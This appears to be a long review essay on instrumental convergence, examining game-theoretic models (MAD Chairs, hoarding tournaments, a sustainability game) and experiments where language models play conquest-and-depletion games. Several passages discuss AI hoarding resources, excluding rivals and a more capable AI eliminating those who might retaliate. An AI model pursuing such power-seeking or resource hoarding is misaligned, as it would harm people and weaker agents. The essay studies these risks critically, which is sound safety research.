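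The fourth premise is partly about time. If a line that reinvests everything grows by 5 per cent a turn and the rest grow by 4 per cent, the faster line needs about 480 turns to go from 1 per cent of the population to half. If it grows by 10 per cent instead, it needs about 82. A small advantage therefore leaves people or other agents a long time to intervene, and Hendrycks proposed that they use it to shape AIs' goals, limit what AIs can do and build institutions that reward cooperation. But a group that restrains itself may lose ground to one that doesn't, so nearly everyone has to accept the restraint.

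### Giving up a goal in order to survive

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) combine selection with reasoning in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They ask when an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, would deliberately change its own final goal. Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to guard their final goals, since a machine that wants paperclips will judge any new goal by how many paperclips it leads to. But a change can pass that test if it makes other agents treat the machine better. For example, others are more likely to believe a promise from a machine that has made itself hate breaking promises. This works only if the machine cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function.

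How much the machine changes its goal depends on its rivals. If it is by far the strongest agent, it has no reason to change. If it has a few powerful neighbours, it modifies its goal somewhat. In what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment, it gives up almost all of its original goal. They define this as an environment in which many AGIs compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind nearby peers is fatal, all have the same technology, and they do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

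They illustrate the result with a story one of them tells his game theory students. A starving city asks Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, for help. He destroys the remaining food and offers to free 70 per cent of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves most. If the survivors could expect a life much better than death, some of those due to starve would mutilate themselves slightly more to take their place. Nearly everyone therefore either accepts death or ends up with a life barely better than death.

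In the model for machines, each agent devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing other agents and the rest to everything else it wants. Each day, agents meet in random pairs and play a game in which they can cooperate reliably only by showing that they value cooperation. Miller and colleagues assume that a higher p always brings in more resources. If many agents can barely survive, each has to raise p to keep up with the others, and p approaches 1. The agents reason about what to do, but selection removes those that reason differently or refuse to change.

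The outcome follows closely from the assumption that raising p is always an advantage, so the paper shows what extreme competition would imply without showing that such competition will occur. It also changes what a hoarder might look like, because agents with p close to 1 still seek resources but get them partly by being reliable allies and poor targets for blackmail. Competition this severe could eliminate concern for paperclips or for people and still leave agents that keep their agreements with one another.

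Miller and colleagues describe two ways in which convergence could fail. First, agents might agree on a maximum for p, much as the people in the story might agree to limit their injuries. They could detect some cheating because utility functions are partly observable, but an agent might reveal a change only to the neighbour it wanted to impress. Second, Aggressive and Passive agents might coexist in a stable mixture. An Aggressive agent does well against a Passive one, but two Aggressive agents waste resources fighting, so neither kind takes over.

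### When taking more stops paying

A 2020 online contest, *The Darwin Game*, had rules that produce such a mixture. Each entrant's program began with 100 copies in a pool, and random pairs played each other repeatedly. Programs that earned more points received more copies in the next round. On each turn, both programs named a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program earned its number in points. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

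One simple program always names 2, another always names 3, and a third alternates between them. The table gives each program's average points per turn, assuming that two alternators start on different numbers.

| Program | Against "always 2" | Against "always 3" | Against an alternator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Alternator | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Whether the greedy program "always 3" spreads depends on the other programs in the pool. If the pool contains only the first two programs, "always 3" starts rare and spreads until it makes up a third of the population, at which point both programs earn 2. If the pool is mostly alternators, "always 3" earns about 1.5 while they earn about 2.5, and it dies out.

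Tournaments of this kind go back to about 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod had programs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, did best. *A new preprint* (2025) reports that Tit for Tat again came first in a reproduction of his second tournament.

### A game with too few chairs

*MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) studies how agents divide resources that two of them cannot both use. In each round, the players choose chairs simultaneously, and a player wins if nobody else chose the same chair. There are more players than chairs, and the game continues indefinitely. "MAD" stands for mutually assured destruction, because two players who insist on the same chair both lose.

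In their example, five players choose among four chairs, A to D, and each win is worth $10. At most three players can win a round, because at least two must share a chair. After three rounds, players 5 and 3 have $20 each, player 1 has $10, and players 2 and 4 have nothing.

The hoarding strategy is called caste. The players who have done best each get their own chair, starting with the least popular chair, while those who have done worst crowd onto the most popular one. The same players therefore lose every time, and in a fixed group everyone keeps their usual chair. Turn-taking reverses the order, so the players who have done worst get their own chairs and the leaders crowd onto the last one.

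The players keep the order by tracking debts. When one player wins a round that another loses, the winner's debt grows by the probability that the loser would have won. Each new round favours the players whom the others owe most. In the example, ranking by debt and ranking by money give the same order.

The next table applies the two strategies to the fourth round, with players switching from caste to turn-taking from the bottom up.

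| Players who take turns | Player 5 | Player 3 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 4 | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | D | C | A | A | 5, 3, 1 |
| 2 and 4 | B | D | C | C | A | 5, 3, 4 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | B | D | D | C | A | 5, 2, 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | B | B | D | C | A | 1, 2, 4 |

When players 2 and 4 switch, player 2 moves to chair C and spoils it for player 1. Player 2 still loses, as it would have on chair A, but its move leaves A free for player 4. Player 1, previously the lowest-ranked winner, now loses if it sticks to caste. If it switches too, it spoils player 3's chair, and player 3 can then spoil player 5's. Hoarding fails because the players it shuts out lose nothing by blocking the hoarders.

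Santos-Lang and Homan prove that if caste and turn-taking are the only possible strategies, and players switch whenever this improves their long-run results, every caste player ends up taking turns or getting the same average result as everyone else. A weak point in the proof is that it compares what the lowest-ranked hoarder gets now with what it would get if everybody took turns, which no player can bring about alone. Player 5 keeps winning until all four other players have switched.

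The paper also describes a third strategy, "gaslighting", in which coalition members take turns among themselves and shut everyone else out. With three players and two chairs, each player wins one round in three if all three take turns, whereas two players who exclude the third each win half the time. Coalition members can use private messages to reshuffle their chairs unpredictably, so that an excluded player can't retaliate against any one of them. With m chairs and n players, each member of a coalition of m wins (2m − n)/m of the time, compared with (m − 1)/n for each player when everyone takes turns.

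| Players, with four chairs | Each coalition member wins | Each player wins if all take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 60% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 25% | 43% |

Exclusion helps a coalition when there are few outsiders and hurts it when there are many, since each outsider can spoil a chair. Santos-Lang and Homan point out that turn-takers could do better if some of those due to lose stepped aside. Every chair could then have a winner, and each player would win m/n of the time, which is 80 per cent with five players. This is a higher win rate than the coalition's whenever there are more than m players, but it requires the whole population to cooperate.

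### Did the tournaments refute Bostrom?

Santos-Lang later ran AI tournaments on games of this type, which he reports in *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, a paper under review. Public information about the tournaments comes from his own posts. One summary, *why we might freely relinquish our autonomy to ai*, names two of the games, the "Lifeboat Problem" and the "Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem". In the second, people choose restaurants without consulting each other, and chance decides who eats at a crowded one. A blocker in this game only halves a hoarder's chance of a meal, so hoarding should be harder to defeat than in MAD Chairs.

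The tournaments added "advised players", who follow a computer's advice, to populations dividing scarce resources. Turn-taking won, and Santos-Lang reports that hoarding backfired against it. People could not easily have used the winning strategy, because it required tracking favours across a whole population. According to the summary, the disadvantage of ignoring the advice grows exponentially as more players follow it. The summary omits the list of entrants, the scoring and the number of rounds, so readers can't tell from it how strong the losing hoarders were.

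Santos-Lang concludes that the tournaments falsify Bostrom's claim that hoarding is a convergent instrumental goal. The tournaments are evidence against the idea that a smart agent will always hoard when resources are scarce. But Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals and situations, so a few games can't refute it. His caveat about rivals of similar power also fits a tournament of evenly matched players fairly well.

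Agents can also want resources without hoarding them. Turn-takers in MAD Chairs share in order to win as many chairs as they can over the long run. Winning a chair doesn't help a player win the next one, as holding matter or energy might. If each win made a player harder to dislodge, an early lead could last.

The most serious objection to Santos-Lang's conclusion is that real agents differ in strength. In MAD Chairs, the weakest player can ruin the strongest player's round by choosing the same chair. But a ruler with an army can keep a subject out of the granary, and a much more capable AI might secure its resources against everyone else. Santos-Lang and Homan anticipate this objection and reply that it is unrealistic to expect fortifications to prevent retribution forever. That may be true over centuries, but a hoarder could do a great deal of harm before its defences failed, including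 killing those who might otherwise have retaliated.

A tournament also tests only the strategies that people enter. In 2025 Santos-Lang and Homan themselves warned that tournaments would be systematically flawed as long as the competitors weren't intelligent enough, and they said language models weren't yet. They had tested five, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and judged that none could play MAD Chairs at the level they wanted. *journalism about game theory could advance ai safety quickly* says that their paper passed peer review and went to an international conference, AAMAS 2025. But the paper's theorem compares turn-taking only with caste, so peer review doesn't extend the result to other strategies.

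Santos-Lang replies that the burden of proof lies with the other side. He argues that nobody should take the threat seriously until at least one harmful instrumental strategy survives testing. In his view, if Bostrom thinks some hoarding strategy would beat the tournament's winner, Bostrom should describe it so that people can enter it, and Santos-Lang has released the software for doing so. The request for testable claims is reasonable, and the software makes it fair.

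However, his own earlier paper already describes a candidate, a coalition of four that excludes a fifth player. It wins 75 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for turn-taking, unless the players can step aside. The burden also depends on how someone wants to use the result. Anyone who wants to rely on powerful machines to take turns needs evidence that they will do so with much weaker agents, and the lack of a winning hoarder in a contest between equals doesn't provide that evidence.

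The tournaments don't test degradation, because the chairs never wear out. In *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026), two players bargain over a renewable resource that can be replete or depleted, and the amount they extract after an agreement depends on its state. MAD Chairs could be changed in a similar way, so that chairs wear out with use and recover when left empty. Turn-taking would still divide the wins evenly, but it has no rule for leaving a chair empty. For example, if five fishing crews took turns at four grounds, with one crew staying ashore each day, they would share the catch fairly but fish every ground every day, leaving none of them time to recover.

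## The sustainability game: industry, armies and a shared biosphere

*Balancing long-term and short-term strategies in a sustainability game* (Bertolotti and Roman, 2024) describes a game in which players build industries and armies. Both can cause lasting depletion of a biosphere that everyone needs, and a conquered player never returns. The biosphere is a single shared stock, so nobody can guard part of it as the Lux agents guarded their woods. The game also differs from MAD Chairs, where players cannot wear out the chairs, and from Harvest, where an agent can put a neighbour out of play for only 25 steps.

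### Four colours of block

The game has four types of block.

| Block | What it stands for | Owner | Brown blocks it uses each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | The biosphere | Nobody | None |
| Green | Sustainable industry | A player | None |
| Black | Non-sustainable industry | A player | 1 |
| Red | Military capacity | A player | 1, unless one of its owner's green blocks supports it |

All players start with the same number of green, black and red blocks. On each turn, a player uses its industry to make new blocks and may attack one other player. Green and black blocks can both produce red ones. A player can also convert black blocks into green or green into black, which destroys the blocks it converts. The biosphere doesn't regrow by itself, but players can use green blocks to make brown ones.

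If a player has b black, g green and r red blocks, the number of brown blocks it uses each turn is

b + max(r − g, 0)

where max(r − g, 0) is the number of red blocks that its green blocks can't support. A player with 8 green and 10 red blocks uses 2 brown blocks a turn. If it adds 5 black blocks, it uses 7. If it adds 2 green blocks instead, it uses none. A player with no black blocks and at least as many green blocks as red can therefore keep an army indefinitely at no ecological cost. Bertolotti and Roman included this rule so that players could compete militarily without having to deplete the biosphere.

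In an attack, both sides lose as many red blocks as the weaker side has. Each red block the attacker has left then captures one industrial block from the defender, black ones first. A player that loses all its industry is out. Suppose an attacker with 10 red blocks attacks a defender with 4 red, 3 black and 5 green. Each side loses 4 red blocks, and the attacker's remaining 6 capture 3 black and 3 green blocks. The defender is still in the game, with 2 green blocks and no army.

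The damage to the biosphere comes from the industry and armies that players build before they fight. Fighting itself does no direct damage. It destroys red blocks, which can only reduce the number of brown blocks that players use. But captured black blocks keep using brown ones for their new owner, so conquest doesn't relieve the pressure on the stock as removing a neighbour did in Harvest.

The equation for captured green blocks doesn't match the rule stated in words. According to the equation, a defender with no black blocks loses no green ones. If the simulation follows the equation, nobody can conquer an all-green player, so going green is a defence as well as a way to save the biosphere.

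The game can end in collapse, domination or coexistence. In a collapse, the brown blocks run out and everyone loses. In domination, one player conquers all the others. In coexistence, several players reach the last turn and all of them win. A player that reaches the last turn gets no bonus if fewer others do, so the rules don't make a rival's defeat valuable in itself.

### Why dirty industry pays sooner

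In the 2024 paper, players have an incentive to pollute because black blocks multiply faster than green ones. *The Evolution of Risk Sensitivity in a Sustainability Game* (Bertolotti and Roman, 2022) gives exact ratios for an earlier version of the game. Each turn, one black block can make another, but it takes two green blocks to make another green one. The table applies these ratios to players who start with two blocks and put everything into growth.

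| Turns | All-black player | All-green player | Brown blocks used by the all-black player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 64 | 15 | 62 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 115 | 2,046 |

Black industry is useful even to a player that only wants green industry. In the 2022 version, two black blocks convert into one green block. A player that grows black for five turns and converts everything on the sixth has 32 green blocks, while one that has been green throughout has about 23. Growing black first produces 126 brown blocks, but the whole group shares the harm. It also offers security, since a player with 64 black blocks can make 64 red ones in one turn, while its green neighbour can make only about 15. Players with very different aims would therefore have the same reason to start with black industry, provided the biosphere lasts long enough for them to convert.

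The rules also give players little sign of the damage they are doing. In the climate model of Rudd-Jones and colleagues, carbon slowed growth, but in this game industry works as well with one brown block left as with 100,000. Depletion doesn't affect players until the stock reaches zero, when they lose everything, so only a forecast can give them a reason to change what they do.

### Players that follow habits

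Bertolotti and Roman turned the game into an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate agents act by their own rules and the overall result emerges. The agents don't search for a winning strategy. Each follows habits defined by 12 numbers:

- Seven production preferences determine how it divides its industrial capacity among the possible uses. If one preference makes up a fifth of the total, about a fifth of the capacity goes to that use.
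- Three attack preferences determine how strongly it favours targets with many black, green or red blocks.
- Two risk sensitivities, one for production and one for attack, range from risk-seeking to risk-averse and never change.

The agents are connected in a network and can attack only their neighbours. An agent that eliminates another takes over its connections, much as a state that conquers a country acquires its borders.

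Each agent also forecasts the biosphere stock by fitting a straight line to it over a number of past turns and extending the line a number of turns ahead. If the line falls below zero, the agent raises its preferences for making green and brown blocks and lowers its preferences for making black ones. One setting determines how fast it adjusts these preferences, up to 20 per cent a turn.

The formula for this response scales the change by the share of the original stock that remains, so an agent reacts only a tenth as strongly when a tenth of the biosphere is left as when all of it is. An early warning therefore has much more effect than a late one. The formula also doesn't change the agent's preferences for making red blocks or choosing targets, so an agent that foresees ruin cleans up its industry but has no rule for disarming or making peace.

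The formula also multiplies the change by the agent's risk sensitivity, which is negative for risk-seeking agents, so a warning would make those agents less sustainable. Yet Bertolotti and Roman write that agents in the model can only learn to be more sustainable.

### Coexistence after conquest

Bertolotti and Roman ran the simulation 100,000 times, for up to 200 turns each. For every run, they drew the settings at random from fixed ranges, including 10 to 200 players and 10,000 to 100,000 brown blocks.

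| Ending | Runs | Average length in turns | Average share of players left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 13,832 | 42 | 17.5% |
| Domination | 1,928 | 63 | 4.0% |
| Coexistence | 84,240 | 200 | 14.5% |

The biosphere usually lasted, and coexistence was by far the most common ending. Bertolotti and Roman call this ending a "collective win", but it was a win only for the survivors, who were on average 14.5 per cent of the players. In a typical game that started with 100 players, other players had conquered about 85 of them by the last turn.

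The share of players left was almost as low in the runs that collapsed, although these lasted only 42 turns on average. This suggests that most of the conquest happens early, whether or not the biosphere collapses. It also makes the number of survivors a poor guide to whether the environment is safe.

Players took a lot of resources from one another in nearly every run, but exhausted the biosphere in about one run in seven. They can do the first without the second because green industry can support armies, and captured industry is as productive for its new owner as for the old one.

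### A table with two labels exchanged

As printed, Bertolotti and Roman's table of average settings for each ending conflicts with their text. They write that scarce resources make collapse more likely, but the column labelled as the surviving scenario has the smallest starting stock, 39,186 brown blocks, and the one labelled as collapse has 56,869.

The printed labels for survival and collapse are almost certainly swapped, and the text is correct. Starting stocks were spread evenly between 10,000 and 100,000, so the average over all runs should be about 55,000. Weighting the three columns by their numbers of runs gives about 42,100 with the printed labels and 54,550 with those two labels exchanged. The average number of players should be about 105, and the same calculation gives 117 with the printed labels and 105 with the exchanged ones. The next table uses the exchanged labels.

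| Average setting | Collapse | Domination | Coexistence | All values sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting stock of brown blocks | 39,186 | 63,600 | 56,869 | 55,000 |
| Starting number of players | 122 | 25 | 104 | 105 |
| Turns forecast ahead | 8.6 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| Past turns used in the forecast | 11.4 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| Maximum adjustment per turn | 4% | 6% | 11% | 10% |

The averages for coexistence are close to those for all runs mainly because most runs ended that way. The columns for collapse and domination are more informative.

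### Stock, rivals and networks

The runs that collapsed had about 320 brown blocks per player, compared with 550 in those that ended in coexistence and 2,550 in those that one player won (average stock divided by average number of players). Scarcity made collapse more likely. One player was more likely to dominate when resources were abundant, because conquering everyone else takes time and a large stock lasts longer. Almost no runs that started with few resources had a single winner.

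This may not contradict Gathering, where agents attacked more when apples were scarce. Those agents had learned when attacking was worthwhile, whereas these agents have no rule that makes them more aggressive as the biosphere shrinks. The starting stock affects how long they can keep fighting before it runs out.

The number of players affected domination most clearly, since one player can defeat 24 rivals more easily than 100. Bertolotti and Roman recommend reducing the number of competitors where possible. This would put less pressure on the stock, but by their results it would also make it easier for one competitor to eliminate the rest.

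The shape of the network mattered more than the number of connections, which had little effect. Bertolotti and Roman compared three types:

- In a random network, any two players are equally likely to be connected.
- In a small-world network, players form clusters with a few long-distance links between them.
- In a scale-free network, most players have few connections and a few hubs have very many.

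Of the runs that ended in domination, 60 per cent used a scale-free network and 10 per cent a random one. Bertolotti and Roman suggest that a strong player at a hub is more likely to have weak neighbours it can conquer. Scale-free networks also collapsed less often, and conditions that led to collapse on other networks often produced a single winner on scale-free ones. Domination was still rare. If each network type accounted for a third of the runs, one player won about 3.5 per cent of the games on scale-free networks and 0.6 per cent of those on random ones.

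### Foresight and speed of adjustment

Bertolotti and Roman identify the starting stock and the speed of adjustment as the strongest influences on collapse. The speed of adjustment matters because growing industries can exhaust even a large stock quickly. For example, if 100 players start with one black block each, double their black blocks every turn and share 50,000 brown blocks, they use 100 brown blocks on the first turn, 200 on the second and so on, and run out on the ninth. With 100,000 brown blocks, they would run out on the tenth, so doubling the stock gains them one turn. The simulated players divided their production among several uses and depleted the stock more slowly, but they too had to convert their industry before it grew too large for the biosphere.

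The same example shows why longer forecasts help. After the seventh turn, 37,300 brown blocks remain, and the players have just used 6,400. An agent that projects this rate of use five turns ahead still predicts no danger. Its first warning comes after the eighth turn, one turn before the end. An agent that looks 20 turns ahead gets its first warning after the sixth turn. A straight-line forecast underestimates a decline that is speeding up, and looking further ahead partly makes up for this.

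Using more past turns in the forecast can make the error worse, because the slow early decline flattens the line. Bertolotti and Roman found no pronounced effect of memory and explain that agents can detect a steady fall from a few readings or from many. But the runs that collapsed used slightly longer memories on average than those that ended in coexistence (11.4 turns compared with 10.4), as one would expect if the decline was speeding up. Seeing further ahead and acting on the warning sooner did help these agents.

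Players also adjusted slowly in the runs that ended in domination. Bertolotti and Roman interpret this as a change of tactics in which agents respond to a shrinking stock by trying to eliminate their competitors instead of cutting consumption, and they report that the course of individual runs confirms this. However, the forecast changes only production preferences, so the agents have no rule for attacking more when the biosphere is in danger. Slow adjustment may instead lead to domination because agents keep more black industry, which grows faster and can support larger armies, so the fighting reaches a decisive result sooner. Testing either explanation would require comparing how often agents attacked before and after their first warning.

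### Is coexistence unstable?

Coexistence was the most common ending, but Bertolotti and Roman consider it the only unstable one, an equilibrium between collapse and domination. They argue that an exhausted biosphere cannot recover and a sole survivor has nobody left to fight, whereas several survivors can still go to war or use up the remaining stock.

The timing of the collapses suggests otherwise. Collapses happened at turn 42 on average, whereas a constant risk over all 200 turns would have put the average at around turn 100, so the danger was concentrated early in the game. Groups that got through this period had usually moved a long way towards green industry, and Bertolotti and Roman report that the survivors in these runs had adapted strongly. The model has no rule for returning to dirty industry once the danger has passed, which makes that change hard to reverse. Bertolotti and Roman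 propose a version in which agents can unlearn sustainable habits, which would better test whether coexistence lasts.

The runs also don't test whether domination is good for the biosphere, because each one stops as soon as one player remains, 63 turns into the game on average, when the winner may still own a lot of black industry. A sole survivor would have the best reason to convert that industry because it would receive all the benefit, like the Harvest agent with the only beam. But a player that follows fixed habits and adjusts slowly could still run out of brown blocks, even without rivals.

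Bertolotti and Roman go further and claim to have shown that the present state of the world is an unstable equilibrium. The model can't support this. They describe it as a simplified setting, not a faithful reproduction of the real world, and they leave out trade, technological change and damage that industry cannot repair, such as extinction.

### When competition ends in collapse

How often each of the three endings occurred depends on the settings Bertolotti and Roman sampled. They acknowledge that coexistence was common partly because most runs had starting stocks and adjustment speeds far from the dangerous values. Drawing the starting stocks from between 1,000 and 10,000 blocks would very probably have produced many more collapses. The 84 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often real competitors preserve what they share. The comparisons between settings are more useful,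 because they show what makes each ending more or less likely under these rules.

The agents were also programmed to show restraint. They turned green when their forecast fell below zero, and the experiment varied how early and how fast they did so. This is good evidence that a response to scarcity can save a shared stock even while conquest continues, but it is no evidence that competitors would develop such a response themselves. A trained agent might learn to let others turn green first, since a player that keeps its black industry grows faster while its neighbours protect the biosphere for everyone.

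Bertolotti and Roman varied the number of players and connections but never turned off attacks, so they also cannot show how much of the depletion was due to military competition. Some depletion would happen even in a peaceful world, because black industry uses brown blocks whether or not anyone has an army. They observe that avoiding conflict does not guarantee survival, which follows from the depletion rule, but peace might still make collapse less likely.

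The game's main limitation as a test of instrumental convergence is that the players' final goals never vary. The players differ in their habits, which the researchers assigned at random, and one with a strong preference for red blocks makes them whether or not they help it survive. The game can therefore test when competition ends in collapse, but not whether agents with different goals would converge on the behaviour that causes it. Testing that would require players that choose their moves in pursuit of a goal. Language models might do this, and *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, by Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues, has them play the same game.

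Bertolotti and Roman's 2022 version comes closer to varying the goal. In games of four, players that scored well left more descendants. The researchers varied how much of the score came from surviving together rather than winning alone. The population evolved to take risks in attacking when shared survival made up less than about 40 per cent of the score, and to be cautious when it made up more.

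## Language models playing the sustainability game

The players in Bertolotti and Roman's simulations followed randomly drawn habits, but a language model can read the rules and choose its own moves. Two studies have used language models as the players, one with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (2025) and one with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini (2026). In both studies, the shared biosphere ran out in many games.

Players might exhaust the biosphere out of ambition, because they accept the damage in order to beat their rivals, or through misjudgement, because they don't foresee that it will run out or think they can repair the damage later. A better forecast should help players that have misjudged, but make little difference to those that knowingly accept the damage.

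### Seven ways to play

Bertolotti and colleagues ran games of up to 100 turns with 5 to 30 agents and 2,000 brown blocks. GPT-4o-mini played every agent. Each turn, it received separate prompts for what to produce and whom to attack, and the agents kept no record of their own past moves. An agent therefore couldn't plan an attack and build the army for it in a single decision.

In the first experiment, each agent's prompt included one of seven strategies.

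| Strategy | What to build | When to attack | If the forecast shows the biosphere running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | As many red blocks as possible | When far stronger than the target | Ignore it |
| Drillbaby | Half black, half red, with no concern about running out of green | Always, if a neighbour is weaker | Not specified |
| Avenger | Not specified | Always, whoever has more black blocks | Not specified |
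| Thirties | Black first, then many red | Not specified | Convert black to green and make brown |
| Balance | A mixture, with green used to make brown | When the forecast turns negative | Attack everyone and convert black to green |
| Peace | Mostly green, a few red | Never | Convert black to green and make brown |
| Green | Green, very few red, and brown | Only when certain to win | Not specified |

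Drillbaby agents survived longest on average, followed by killers, and green agents survived the shortest. Hardly any of these games reached turn 100, so agents that survived long had usually escaped conquest until the biosphere ran out or one player won. Aggression protected an agent from its neighbours but shortened the game for everyone.

In the second experiment, agents could be only killers or green. Killers lasted about as long as before, while green agents lasted much longer because more of their neighbours were peaceful. In the third, every agent was green, and all 50 games ended in coexistence. The agents still attacked one another at times, but the biosphere never ran out. This shows that GPT-4o-mini can follow an instruction to conserve, but not that it would choose to, since the green strategy told agents to spend most of their green blocks on making brown ones.

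Coexistence was rare whenever killers were in the game. The paper's averages and standard deviations imply that it happened in two games in the seven-strategy experiment and one in the two-strategy experiment. The slides for a talk on the study, *LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game* by Bertolotti, Carucci and colleagues, give a rate of 0.5 per cent for both experiments. That rate can't come from 50 games, because one game would be 2 per cent.

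### Two rows with the wrong labels

The paper's table of settings for the seven-strategy games lists averages of about 3 agents and up to 17.69 links per agent. The labels on those two rows are almost certainly swapped, because every game started with at least five agents and no agent had more than five links. The paper also describes the row for forecast length as the length of the game, but that row gives 6.5 turns for games that ended in coexistence, which by definition lasted 100 turns.

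The next table corrects these labels and adds the other experiments in which games ended in different ways.

| Strategies and ending | Agents | Links per agent | Turns forecast ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven: collapse | 17.7 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Seven: domination | 13.6 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Seven: coexistence | 7.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Two: collapse | 18.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Two: domination | 12.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
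| Two: coexistence | 25.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| None: collapse | 17.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| None: coexistence | 15.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

Bertolotti and colleagues compared the first two experiments and concluded that games with two strategies had many more agents and far fewer links, but that contrast appears only because the results were mislabeled. With the labels corrected, the settings for collapse and domination are much the same in both experiments, and the averages for coexistence come from too few games to compare.

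### Playing without a strategy

In the last set of games, agents received the rules and the state of the game but no strategy. Of these games, 38.78 per cent ended in coexistence and the rest in collapse, and no agent dominated. The percentage matches 19 games out of 49, so one of the planned 50 is probably missing.

Bertolotti and colleagues write that no agent succeeded in eliminating all the others "or even attempted to". The way the games ended can't show that no agent tried, because an agent could have been conquering its neighbours when the biosphere ran out. The separate requests for production and attack may also have made conquest harder to plan, but they didn't make domination impossible, since agents playing killer sometimes achieved it under the same arrangement. The absence of domination is therefore fair evidence that GPT-4o-mini was less aggressive when it wasn't told to be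 aggressive.

The slides describe the model's natural behaviour as more cooperative and sustainable than its behaviour under a strategy. This is true compared with the mixed games, but not with the all-green games. About three in five games without a strategy collapsed, while none of the all-green games did.

The paper suggests that groups survived because they had more foresight and fewer links. Its table contradicts the second explanation, because the surviving groups had more links on average (3.63 compared with 2.93), though a gap of that size could easily be chance in 49 games. Bertolotti and Roman had also found that the number of links had little effect on their rule-following agents.

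Groups that survived forecast 7.16 turns ahead on average, while those that collapsed forecast 3.43. The gap is about seven times its standard error, assuming 19 games of one kind and 30 of the other, which is much too large to be chance.

"Foresight" here came from the prompt, not from the model's abilities. According to the slides, the program made a straight-line forecast, like the one in the earlier simulations, and added a sentence to the prompt saying how many brown blocks would be left after a certain number of turns, which the researchers set at random. The same model with the same task usually ruined the biosphere when the forecast was for three turns ahead and usually preserved it when the forecast was for seven. An agent willing to destroy the biosphere to win would have had no reason to change course after reading the forecast, so these collapses look like misjudgement.

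Forecasts mattered much less in the games with killers. With two strategies, the average forecast was about five turns whether a game ended in collapse or domination. Agents with the killer strategy were instructed to ignore the forecast, so a longer one couldn't help them. Collapse in those games came from ambition that the researchers had given the agents.

### A repair that does nothing

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), the researchers falsely told agents in the prompt that green industry could restore the biosphere by making new brown blocks. In the simulation, green blocks could offset the damage done by red ones, but used brown blocks could not be replaced. The researchers call this false information "gaslighting" and compare it to misleading environmental claims by companies.

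Each game had 20 agents, all played by gpt-5-mini, and lasted up to 40 turns. Agents had about five neighbours on average, and each started with 5 black, 5 red and 10 green blocks. The green blocks could support all the red ones, so only the black ones used up the biosphere. The group therefore began by using 20 × 5 = 100 brown blocks a turn.

| Starting stock | Turns it would last at the starting rate | Average use per turn that would empty it in 40 turns |
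|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 100 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 150 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 250 |

A group with 6,000 blocks or more could have kept its starting industry for the whole game without risk. If it collapsed, it must have expanded its black industry, or built more red blocks than its green ones could support, until average use of the biosphere was at least 50% higher than at the start. A group with 2,000 blocks had to cut back to survive, and it could, because the rules still allowed agents to convert black blocks to green. If all the agents had done this at once, their use of the biosphere would have fallen close to zero.

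Every condition included the false claim about repair, so the study can't show what effect the claim had. It may have encouraged agents to expand first and clean up later. But agents that spent green blocks on useless repairs had fewer left for making red ones, which may have slowed the arms race.

### More attacks and more biosphere

Bhandary and colleagues began with 96 games, one for each combination of stock and communication settings. Agents always knew who their neighbours were, but could see what those neighbours owned in only half of the games.

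The agents that couldn't see their neighbours' holdings rarely attacked, yet 39 of their 48 games ended in collapse, and an average of 3.5 per cent of the biosphere remained across all 48. The agents that could see them attacked nearly three times as often, and 22.6 per cent of the biosphere remained. When games started with a stock of 10,000 blocks, all those with visible holdings ended in coexistence, compared with 62 per cent of those with hidden holdings.

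The games with more attacks left more of the biosphere, which is the opposite of what we would expect if conquest were the main cause of depletion. This may be because battles destroy red blocks, which can lower the use of brown ones, or because agents with hidden neighbours built large armies in case those neighbours were strong. The researchers recorded the number of blocks of each colour on every turn, which would help to test both explanations, but they don't report such a test.

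They then kept neighbours visible, used only the three largest stocks, and let agents declare whom they would attack on the next turn, if anyone. The declarations weren't binding.

| | Without declarations | With declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Games ending in collapse | 40% | 7% |
| Games ending in coexistence | 60% | 88% |
| Biosphere left | 26.2% | 42.3% |
| Attacks per game | 303 | 334 |
| Survival rate per agent | 0.65 | 0.35 |

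The percentages are consistent with 15 games without declarations and 60 with them. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between six collapses in 15 games and four in 60. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that declarations "organised" the agents' conflict rather than making them peaceful, and that the organised conflict eliminated more agents and left a smaller group with a healthier biosphere.

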